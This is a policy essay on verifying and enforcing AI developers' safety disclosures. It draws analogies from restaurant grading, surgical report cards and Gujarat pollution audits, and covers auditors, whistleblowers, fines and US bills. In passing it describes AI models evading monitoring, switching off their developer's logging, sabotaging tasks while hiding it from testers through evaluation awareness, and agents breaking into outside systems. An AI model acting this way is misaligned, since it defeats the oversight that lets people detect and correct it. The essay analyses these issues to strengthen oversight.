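Restaurants may have done just enough cleaning to reach 90, the lowest score that earns an A. They could also pay for another inspection, and nearly a quarter of those that scored below 90 had an A within a day. But far more restaurants scored exactly 90 than paid for a second visit, so inspectors' discretion is a likely cause of the many 90s. An inspector can often choose between a two-point and a four-point deduction for the same dirty surface. One inspector told a newspaper in 1980 that some colleagues would give a B for an 89, but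 said, "I usually warn somebody at that point".

The scores behind the grades still helped predict later scores. A restaurant with fewer than 95 points had a 47% chance of scoring at least 95 next time, compared with 80% for restaurants with 95 or more. That supports Ho's case for publishing the detailed records. In *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, Makofske (2020) argues that letter grades create a stronger incentive than numerical scores do to manipulate results just below a boundary.

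AI developers have more freedom than San Diego's restaurants because they write the grading scheme and grade themselves. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI read its own ambiguous framework in a way that let it release a "high" risk model without the safeguards its critics expected. A developer can also change the scheme. Suppose its framework requires extra safeguards for any model that completes half of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model completes 53%. The developer could raise the threshold to 60% and, under California's law, would have up to 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Those reasons might be good, since tests are sometimes faulty, but a company that has just seen an inconvenient result is badly placed to judge.

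Legislators could require developers to publish the model's actual score beside the old and new thresholds, and to wait 60 days before relying on a looser one. Stricter thresholds could apply at once. The wait would keep a developer on the old threshold for two months even if everyone agreed it was wrong, and people would dispute which changes counted as looser. Publishing exact scores on some tests could also show criminals which model to try.

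In New York, where inspectors used more complicated criteria, Ho found that a restaurant's score was a poor predictor of how clean it would be later. The grading system also led the city to shift inspectors' time from the most dangerous restaurants to resolving disputes over grades. An AI office with two employees could easily make the same mistake by arguing over the wording of frameworks.

### Choosing the cases

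A firm can also make its published results look better by taking on easier cases. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published "report cards" on heart bypass surgery to help patients find good surgeons and hospitals. But a surgeon can lower a death rate by refusing the patients most likely to die. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 healthier patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 sicker ones, of whom 10% die. The overall death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away half of the sicker patients, the rate falls to 2% with no improvement in skill. Officials can adjust for how ill patients are, but a surgeon who examines a patient may see dangers that the official data leave out.

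*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) used national records of elderly patients and found that the report cards did lead doctors and hospitals to select their patients. Spending on care rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. One benefit was that a larger share of the sicker heart patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*. The study concluded that the harm outweighed the benefit, at least in the short run.

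AI developers can choose their tests instead of their patients. A company that runs 30 tests for dangerous abilities might describe the ten with the most reassuring results. It might test an early version of a model and release a later one, or choose how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will usually see it fail. With 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

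1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

A developer could truthfully report that the model fails 95% of the time, although a patient criminal would very likely succeed.

A law could set a few compulsory tests, with a fixed number of attempts and the same tools for every model, and require developers to list every other test they ran. Developers could then train their models for the compulsory tests, or the questions could get into the training data by accident, and Shen and colleagues note that such contamination is hard to verify. A government institute could keep the questions secret, but outside researchers then could not judge whether the questions were any good. Some companies might also run fewer other tests if they had to list them.

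The benefit for heart patients is a reason not to make every test compulsory. Some selection is sensible, since a model built for biology needs more biological tests than one built to write software. Developers should be free to add tests for a particular model, but not to substitute them for the common ones.

### Filing something vague

Developers have already disclosed little under one loosely worded rule, California's training-data law AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. Shen and colleagues traced how the bill weakened as it moved through the Legislature. Opponents said it was technically unrealistic and would expose trade secrets. Legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", let developers give the number of data points in general ranges, and exempted some uses, such as operating aircraft.

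In a short document, OpenAI said that its data included publicly available material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. That description could fit almost any large model. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, including advertising and YouTube, though it acknowledged that its data might include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item in the law. Shen and colleagues judged that none of the three disclosures was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that the law destroyed trade secrets and forced the company to speak.

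The companies had good reasons to be vague. A developer that names the books it trained on gives their authors evidence for a copyright lawsuit, while AB 2013 carries a penalty of at most $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer could rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. A vague summary may be even better for the developer, because it reveals little and lets the developer say it complied.

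The EU tried to prevent vagueness with a template that sets out what a training data summary must contain. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) assessed five summaries, mostly from developers of open models, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Four passed, including the one for Apertus, a Swiss model, which got top marks throughout. The one for Microsoft's Phi failed. But in March 2026, seven months after the duty began, the researchers could find no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. At best, leading companies had published a paragraph or two about data in other documents. The Commission could not yet fine companies for breaching the duty.

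Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can complete the template, rich companies can too. They are right about the effort involved, but the successful summaries came from developers who already publish their models and data, and so have few secrets to lose. Those summaries don't show that a template would get the same detail from a company that competes on its data and faces copyright lawsuits. A template does make a refusal easier to see, because an empty box is obvious, whereas readers can disagree about whether a paragraph is "high-level" enough.

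A template would also improve the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. It could include questions on how many tasks the company monitored, how often the model evaded a control, how the company responded, and whether the model was helping to train another. The company in the example would then have to report its 6 cases in 2,000. Answers this detailed would be more damaging if they leaked. Developers might also look only for the faults listed in the template, so it would need at least one open question about anything else that worried the staff.

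## Can an outsider tell whether a filing is true?

A template can require a developer to report how often its model evaded a control, but the number may be wrong. An official who read "6 cases in 2,000" could not tell from the form whether the true count was 60. Outsiders can check some claims about computing power remotely, but most of the other evidence is on the developer's own computers, so an auditor has to inspect it there. An experiment with polluting factories in India suggests that what auditors report depends heavily on who hires them.

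### Computing power

Suppose a developer calculates that its latest run took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the American threshold. Its cloud provider's bills show that it rented 30,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, together they could have done at most 2.6 × 10^26. Large runs typically achieve perhaps 30% to 50% of the maximum, so the real total was probably between 7.8 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26. That range includes the developer's figure, but also totals well above the threshold.

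Electricity use gives a rougher answer. If each chip, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the run uses about 100 gigawatt-hours, and the power company has the meter readings. An official estimating compute from those readings would have to guess both the efficiency and the power per chip. If the power could be between 1.2 and 1.6 kilowatts, the total could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. An official who didn't know which generation of chip was used could be wrong by another factor of two or more, because newer chips do more work with the same power.

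A bigger problem is that the same data centre may also answer customers' questions and run hundreds of small experiments, and neither the bill nor the meter shows how much of the total went into one model. The pattern of power use gives only a hint, since customer traffic tends to rise and fall with the time of day, while a training run draws power fairly steadily for weeks. If a developer uses several cloud providers, each has only part of the record, and a developer that owns its data centres may have no rental bill.

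Outside records are better for ruling out training runs than for confirming them. A company with 2,000 such chips would need more than a year and a half to reach 10^26 FLOP, even at perfect efficiency. If a company with 100,000 chips says it has never trained a large model, that claim warrants follow-up.

An auditor inside the company could do much better. Training software normally logs its progress and regularly saves a copy of the weights. The auditor could take the numbers of parameters and tokens from these records and apply the 6 × N × D rule. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N should count only the parameters used.) The auditor could also restart the run from a saved copy, repeat 1% of it and check whether the resulting weights nearly match the ones the developer recorded. A match would be good evidence that the logs are genuine,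 but the developer could still have left out a later stage of training. To catch this, the auditor could compare the chip-hours in the logs with those on the bills and ask what any unlogged hours were used for.

### Tests and their results

An outside tester can confirm the results of tests it ran itself. For everything else, an auditor needs the developer's test plans and logs. If the developer ran a test and left it out of the filing, the only evidence is in those records and in what its staff remember.

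Anyone can repeat a test on a released model, though the developer may have tested a different version with fewer safeguards. Results also depend on how hard the testers tried, and an auditor would have to read the test transcripts to judge that. A more reliable check would be to give another team the saved model the developer tested and see whether that team can get it to do more.

More effort doesn't help much if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, found in joint work with OpenAI that this awareness affects how models behave.

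Suppose a model sabotages one task in 1,000 when it doesn't suspect a test. If it never recognised tests, the chance that a tester would catch it at least once in 200 tasks would be:

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

If the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, only 20 of the tasks are informative, and the chance of seeing any sabotage falls to about 2%. The developer could truthfully report that it had seen none, even though the model would commit about 1,000 acts of sabotage over a million real tasks.

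Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two more reasons to distrust tests of a finished model shortly before release. Some of the worst risks may arise long before release, during internal use, when a model might try to corrupt its successor's training. Other risks depend as much on the company as on the model, including on whether the company's monitors cover every use. Apollo argues that a final test could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does evaluation work inside developers, but its argument about timing is sound.

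### Safeguards and incidents

Outsiders can check some safeguards themselves. If a developer says its public model refuses to help with biological weapons, researchers can try to make it help. A single success shows a weakness in the safeguard, but researchers can also fail to get past a weak one.

Internal safeguards are harder to check. Only the company has the access records, software settings and alerts that would show that it protects its weights or monitors its own models. Even those show only that a safeguard exists. To find out whether it works, someone has to attack it with the company's permission. Outside researchers who did this at a leading developer found several ways for a model to avoid monitoring.

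A claim that nothing went wrong is the hardest to confirm. Outside victims have some of the evidence, as Hugging Face did, but if a model misbehaves entirely inside the company, there is no outside victim. An auditor could search a random sample of the model's activity logs if the company kept complete logs and the model had not altered them. The auditor and the company would also need a shared definition of an incident, or they could get different counts from the same logs.

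### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required some heavily polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. Even so, a factory could reportedly buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, less than it cost to take the measurements.

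*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement at 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool. The other plants paid their auditors about 24,000 on average. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the engineers', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

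The researchers also had engineers recheck some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as only just within it. The engineers found that 59% exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new arrangement cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

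Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the new arrangement did not succeed merely by attracting more honest firms.

The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most. Those plants had good reason to worry about an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

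The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, the fee, the rechecks or the bonuses had the largest effect. They think each change supports the others. Without rechecks, for example, an assigned auditor could still take a bribe. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system reported 39% of smoke readings as just within the limit, but the engineers found only 14% in that range.

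Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. Gujarat's auditors had legal limits to check against and standard instruments to measure with, and AI auditors mostly lack both. But rechecking an auditor's work would be easier in AI. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so an engineer who arrives ten days later may get a different reading even if the auditor was honest, whereas another team could repeat an AI auditor's test on exactly the same saved weights.

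### The new audit laws

When annual audits begin in Illinois in 2028, large developers will hire their own auditors and can look for lenient ones, as Gujarat's factories did. A well-known AI auditor might have more to lose from a scandal than a small firm in Ahmedabad, but it would have very few possible clients, and losing one could cost it much of its income. Illinois could instead assign the auditors, collect their fees from all the developers, and pay a second team to repeat a sample of the tests. The second team might be hard to find, since few people outside the developers can do this work.

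California has begun to regulate AI auditors, but SB 53 does not yet require frontier developers to have an audit. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. After that, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. The governor's office called the laws the first of their kind in the country, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

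OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Auditors do need agreed standards, but these may develop faster once auditors have real cases to argue about.

A register can keep out incompetent auditors, but Gujarat also certified its auditors, and they still filed false reports while the factories chose and paid them.

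A newer California proposal is closer to what worked. On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers. According to her office's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), the bill would define large developers as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, instead of defining them by revenue. It would also require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and extend incident reporting to cases like the summer's break-ins.

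If the state assigns the evaluators, a developer can't choose a lenient one. Gujarat's results suggest that the state should also control the evaluators' pay and have someone recheck their work. An evaluator who spends years at one company may start to see things as it does, so the state would probably need to rotate evaluators, even though each new team would have to learn the company's systems.

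### Evaluators already inside

Anthropic and OpenAI have already given outside evaluators access, on terms they agreed with the evaluators. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it could not publish all its safety evidence because some would help criminals or competitors. It would instead show the evidence to outsiders, who would publish their conclusions. It said that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

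In November, OpenAI announced its own pilot with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to undermine their own safety controls or those of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

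| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish | Company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Publishes its own assessments, and can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depend on them | No veto, but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope covering training, tests and internal use | Publishes reports, and can explain the conditions and limits of its work | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
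| Transluce at OpenAI | On-site staff for six weeks, reviewing internal alignment tests | Publishes its own assessment | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators and welcomed the voluntary step, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's promise. An evaluator with a narrow scope can confirm only the parts of a filing it was invited to examine, and a company with something to hide would exclude it from that scope.

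METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an insider can add. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR could read the private version of the same report, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement wasn't false, but no outsider could have known how close the estimate was to two.

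METR also made its own estimate after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff concluded that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by 1.3 or three times the earlier rate.

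Readers can't check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and said it was removing what could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could itself be dangerous. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public therefore now has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

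METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, so it avoided one of the pressures that Gujarat's auditors faced. But Anthropic still chose METR, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. A state official with a right to see the unredacted report could check whether the redactions hid anything embarrassing, without revealing Anthropic's research methods to competitors.

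### Whistleblowers

Employees can expose a false filing without an auditor's visit. The people who ran a test know whether the company left it out of the filing, and those who investigated a break-in know whether it was as minor as the company claimed. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks from retaliation if they tell the Attorney General about a violation of the law, including a false statement.

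SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrower than the bill's early supporters wanted. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for limiting who qualified and weakening the safeguards. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments removed contractors from the protection. Contractors often have the evidence an official would need. For example, an outside firm ran the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, and SB 53 would not have covered a contractor there who disagreed with Anthropic's account.

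"Illusion" is too strong, though. California's general whistleblower law already protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of a statute. A developer's accountant who saw that the company had left out half of its chip-hours would have that protection even without SB 53. An independent contractor isn't an employee, so they might not be protected by either law.

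Another amendment exempted false statements that a developer makes in good faith. This is reasonable, because otherwise a company could face a penalty for an honest mistake in a difficult test. But it means an engineer who proves a filing wrong has not necessarily proved that the company broke the law.

Staff may also never see the filing. A company can restrict its confidential summaries about internal use to a few lawyers and managers. The engineer who counted 60 cases of switched-off logging can't object to a summary that gives the number as 6 if she never sees it. A law could require the company to show each summary to the people who did the work it describes, and to record any disagreement. This would add little risk of a leak, because those people would already know most of what the summary contains. Bauer-Kahan could add this requirement to AB 1, which would strengthen whistleblower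 protections.

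## What does enforcement depend on?

An engineer or auditor can prove a filing false, but only an authority can fine the company or stop the work the filing describes. To do so, the authority needs the power to investigate and to act on its findings, and penalties large enough for the company to notice. The law must also survive court challenges and stay in force after the government that passed it leaves office. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers than any American state, but even its fines are smaller than they look.

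### Fines

If a company cares only about money, a fine deters it when:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the authority catches and fines the company, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule. If a company has a 20% chance of paying SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, its expected fine is $200,000. A developer at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million a year takes in that much in about three and a half hours.

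Suppose that developer could release a model a month early by leaving a bad test result out of its report. If only a tenth of the extra month's revenue is profit, it would gain $4.2 million. At the same odds, the fine would have to exceed $21 million to make concealment unprofitable on average. New York's RAISE Act allows fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, both far too small to do that.

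The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, and a 20% chance of paying it costs €120 million on average. If an early release brought in a tenth of the developer's monthly revenue, about €167 million, the gain would still exceed the expected fine.

A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would impose fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. A company that hid an incident for 90 days could owe $90 million, or $18 million on average if it had a 20% chance of being fined. That would deter the smaller developer in these examples but not the larger one, because the daily amount doesn't grow with revenue. A daily fine set as a percentage of revenue would deter both.

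Making a fine more likely works as well as making it larger, but regulators often neglect the likelihood, as the FDA did with clinical trial results that were reported late.

### Publicity

Bad publicity can cost a company more than the fine that caused it. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty above a cutoff, usually around $40,000. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared penalties just above the cutoff with those just below it. The offenders in the two groups were much alike, so any later difference probably came from the press release.

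After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and injuries fell too. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Employers seem to have feared costly reactions from their own workers.

AI developers might respond in a similar way, since they compete for a small number of researchers who can easily find another job. But OSHA's press releases named the offender, and California will publish only an anonymised summary of incident reports, so its emergency office can't use OSHA's cheapest tool. The Attorney General can still create publicity by suing a company. A press release would have added little to the already enormous coverage of the Hugging Face break-in, but it would matter more for failures that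 outsiders haven't heard about, which California keeps confidential.

### Finding out what happened

The EU's AI Office can fine a company just for withholding documents, refusing access to a model or giving inaccurate answers, according to Wilson Sonsini. The office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those don't settle the matter. A company that knows the office can use those powers has more reason to cooperate, which makes the dialogue quicker.

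California's emergency office cannot compel a company to answer questions about an incident report. If the report's short description leaves out how a model escaped, the office can ask, but the company can decline to answer.

California's Attorney General is better placed because state law gives the office a general power to issue subpoenas in its investigations, so its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in doesn't have to rely on what OpenAI chooses to publish. New York's Attorney General also has broad powers to investigate businesses, but the RAISE Act does not apply until January.

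The Federal Trade Commission has gone further without any AI disclosure law, using its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives.

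That power could make mandatory publication more useful. If a developer publishes a safety framework and doesn't follow it, the framework is evidence that the developer may have misled its customers. The commission would still have to show that the broken promise mattered to consumers, which is easier to show for a promise about privacy than for one about how a developer supervises an unreleased model.

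No fine from any of these inquiries, or from the European Commission's requests for information, was publicly known by early December. Four or five months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, so the absence of fines is weak evidence of how the cases will end. It also means that no developer yet knows from experience what the penalty is for a false or missing report.

### OpenAI's request to California

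California's investigators also have to find a rule that OpenAI broke. The state's emergency office had concluded that the break-in didn't require a report, and a subpoena can't create that requirement.

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to close part of the gap. It wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. OpenAI had opposed California's first attempt at such a law, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and supported SB 53 only after he signed it.

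The company defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but probably not the German wiki, where the agents stole no secrets, or the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A model that switched off its own developer's logging wouldn't count either, because the definition covers only other organisations' security controls.

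Some observers suspected OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, a chief executive, thought smaller competitors might struggle to pay for the safeguards (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI said its own safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The objection has some force for a new developer with little revenue. But anyone who can pay for a run of 10^26 FLOP can probably also pay to monitor it, and a rule can be good for the public even if it benefits the company that proposed it.

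The request came too late for California's legislative session, which ended on August 31, and no such amendment appears to have passed. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 includes part of the idea. If legislators pass it in 2027 as an ordinary bill, it will probably take effect about a year and a half after the break-in that prompted it.

### The power to suspend a run

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, two days after OpenAI explained the break-in. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive developers' reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Current disclosure laws give no American official that power.

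The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how a suspension would work. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, which would expire after 45 days. Unless the danger was too urgent, the Secretary would have to warn the developer beforehand and give it a chance to fix the problem. A final order would require written findings and expire after 90 days unless renewed with a fresh finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

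The threshold is high, but perhaps not as high as it sounds. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, and defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A developer would argue in court that Congress meant something more urgent.

The bill's definition of a reportable incident is much wider than the states'. Unauthorised access to model weights would count even if nobody was hurt, and so would any "loss of control" of a model. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly have qualified. The developer would have had to report it within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports, and could sue over violations.

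Critics of the bill point out that it compels reports but provides nobody to investigate them. It requires as little information in each report as California does, and the Under Secretary may ask for more by regulation but doesn't have to. The bill gives the office no general power to subpoena a developer. In aviation, by contrast, one system collects confidential reports of near misses, and after a crash the National Transportation Safety Board sends investigators who can compel evidence.

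The criticism is fair for most developers but overstated for the largest. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The organisation would have access to the company's unredacted records, staff and systems, and report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, and could demand the full report and the material behind it. These organisations would do the work of investigators, though the developer would choose and pay them, as the factories in Gujarat did. Perhaps five companies are large enough to qualify. If a smaller developer lost control of a model, the Under Secretary would get the short report but could not order an extra assessment.

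For the hypothetical model that switched off its logging, the extra assessment would probably be more useful than the suspension power. Six cases in 2,000 might not persuade a court that the model presented a catastrophic risk. But the Under Secretary could order an assessment in October to find out why the model switched off the logging, and the answer might justify a suspension or show that nothing was wrong. The bill wouldn't make the company postpone its November run until the assessment was finished.

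Enforcement also depends heavily on the Secretary of Commerce. According to the summary, the suspension procedure is the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary opposed regulating AI, or had been lobbied successfully, no other agency could step in because of such a risk.

In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of those bills had reached the House floor. On November 19 three other members of Congress published an outline for a competing bipartisan bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill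 it hasn't passed by then lapses. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has said he expects a national law early in the next Congress.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A company that doesn't want to file a report can therefore argue that the law requiring it violates the company's freedom of speech.

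Courts readily accept some compulsory disclosure. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. The government usually has to prove much more to compel other statements, including that the requirement will help.

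The conflict minerals rule failed this harder test. It required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that this requirement was unconstitutional. The majority held that *Zauderer* covered only advertising and labels at the point of sale, not reports to investors. It also thought the phrase was controversial, because it made a company confess to some moral responsibility for a war, and it found no good evidence that the statement would reduce the violence. The court struck down only the required statement, so companies still had to trace their minerals and file reports.

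Two 2024 decisions matter more in California because they come from the federal appeals court that covers the state. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children. Although the reports would have been confidential, the court thought the requirement was probably unconstitutional because it made companies give opinions about potential harm. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ruled against a law that made social media companies explain to the state how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

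xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013, California's training-data law, combines a similar free speech argument with its claim about trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. The refusal did not settle whether the law is constitutional, and a company that identified a specific secret might do better.

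SB 53 would face the same questions. A training run's FLOP count, its dates and how often a model evaded a control are facts, much like the tonnes of a chemical that a factory releases. A summary of catastrophic risk is closer to an opinion and resembles the reports that the court rejected in *NetChoice*. California could reply that those reports concerned what children might see online, which is itself speech, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and physical harm. That difference is real, but a court might not accept it.

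Legislators can make disclosure rules easier to defend in court by asking for numbers wherever possible and letting companies add their own interpretation. A duty to report a result such as "6 of 2,000 tasks" is easier to defend than a duty to say whether the risk is acceptable. The number is also more useful to an official, who can compare it with last quarter's.

### Will the duty last?

A president or department can quickly abolish an enforcement body that has no basis in statute. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the aviation investigators. The board had no subpoena power and was based on an executive order, not a statute. Even so, its 2024 report on a break-in at Microsoft identified the failures that had let the attackers in, and the company changed its practices. In January 2025, while the board was investigating a Chinese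 intrusion into American telephone networks, the department dissolved it by memo. Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report planned training runs, ended the same month.

A statute is harder to remove, but legislators can postpone or override it. The EU recently delayed its main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, though Wilson Sonsini notes that the change did not affect the duties on general-purpose models.

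The American state laws are more exposed because Congress can override (preempt) them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration also needs Congress. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on developing models for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

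The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower. It would stop states from imposing duties on developers related to outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Its sponsors named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

One national rule is simpler for developers than three similar state rules, and the federal duty to report incidents would be stronger than any of the state ones. But states would lose the ability to set stricter rules, as New York did when it required reports within 72 hours after California had allowed 15 days. Enforcement would also depend more on the federal government. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, and it provides no budget beyond developers' registration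 fees.

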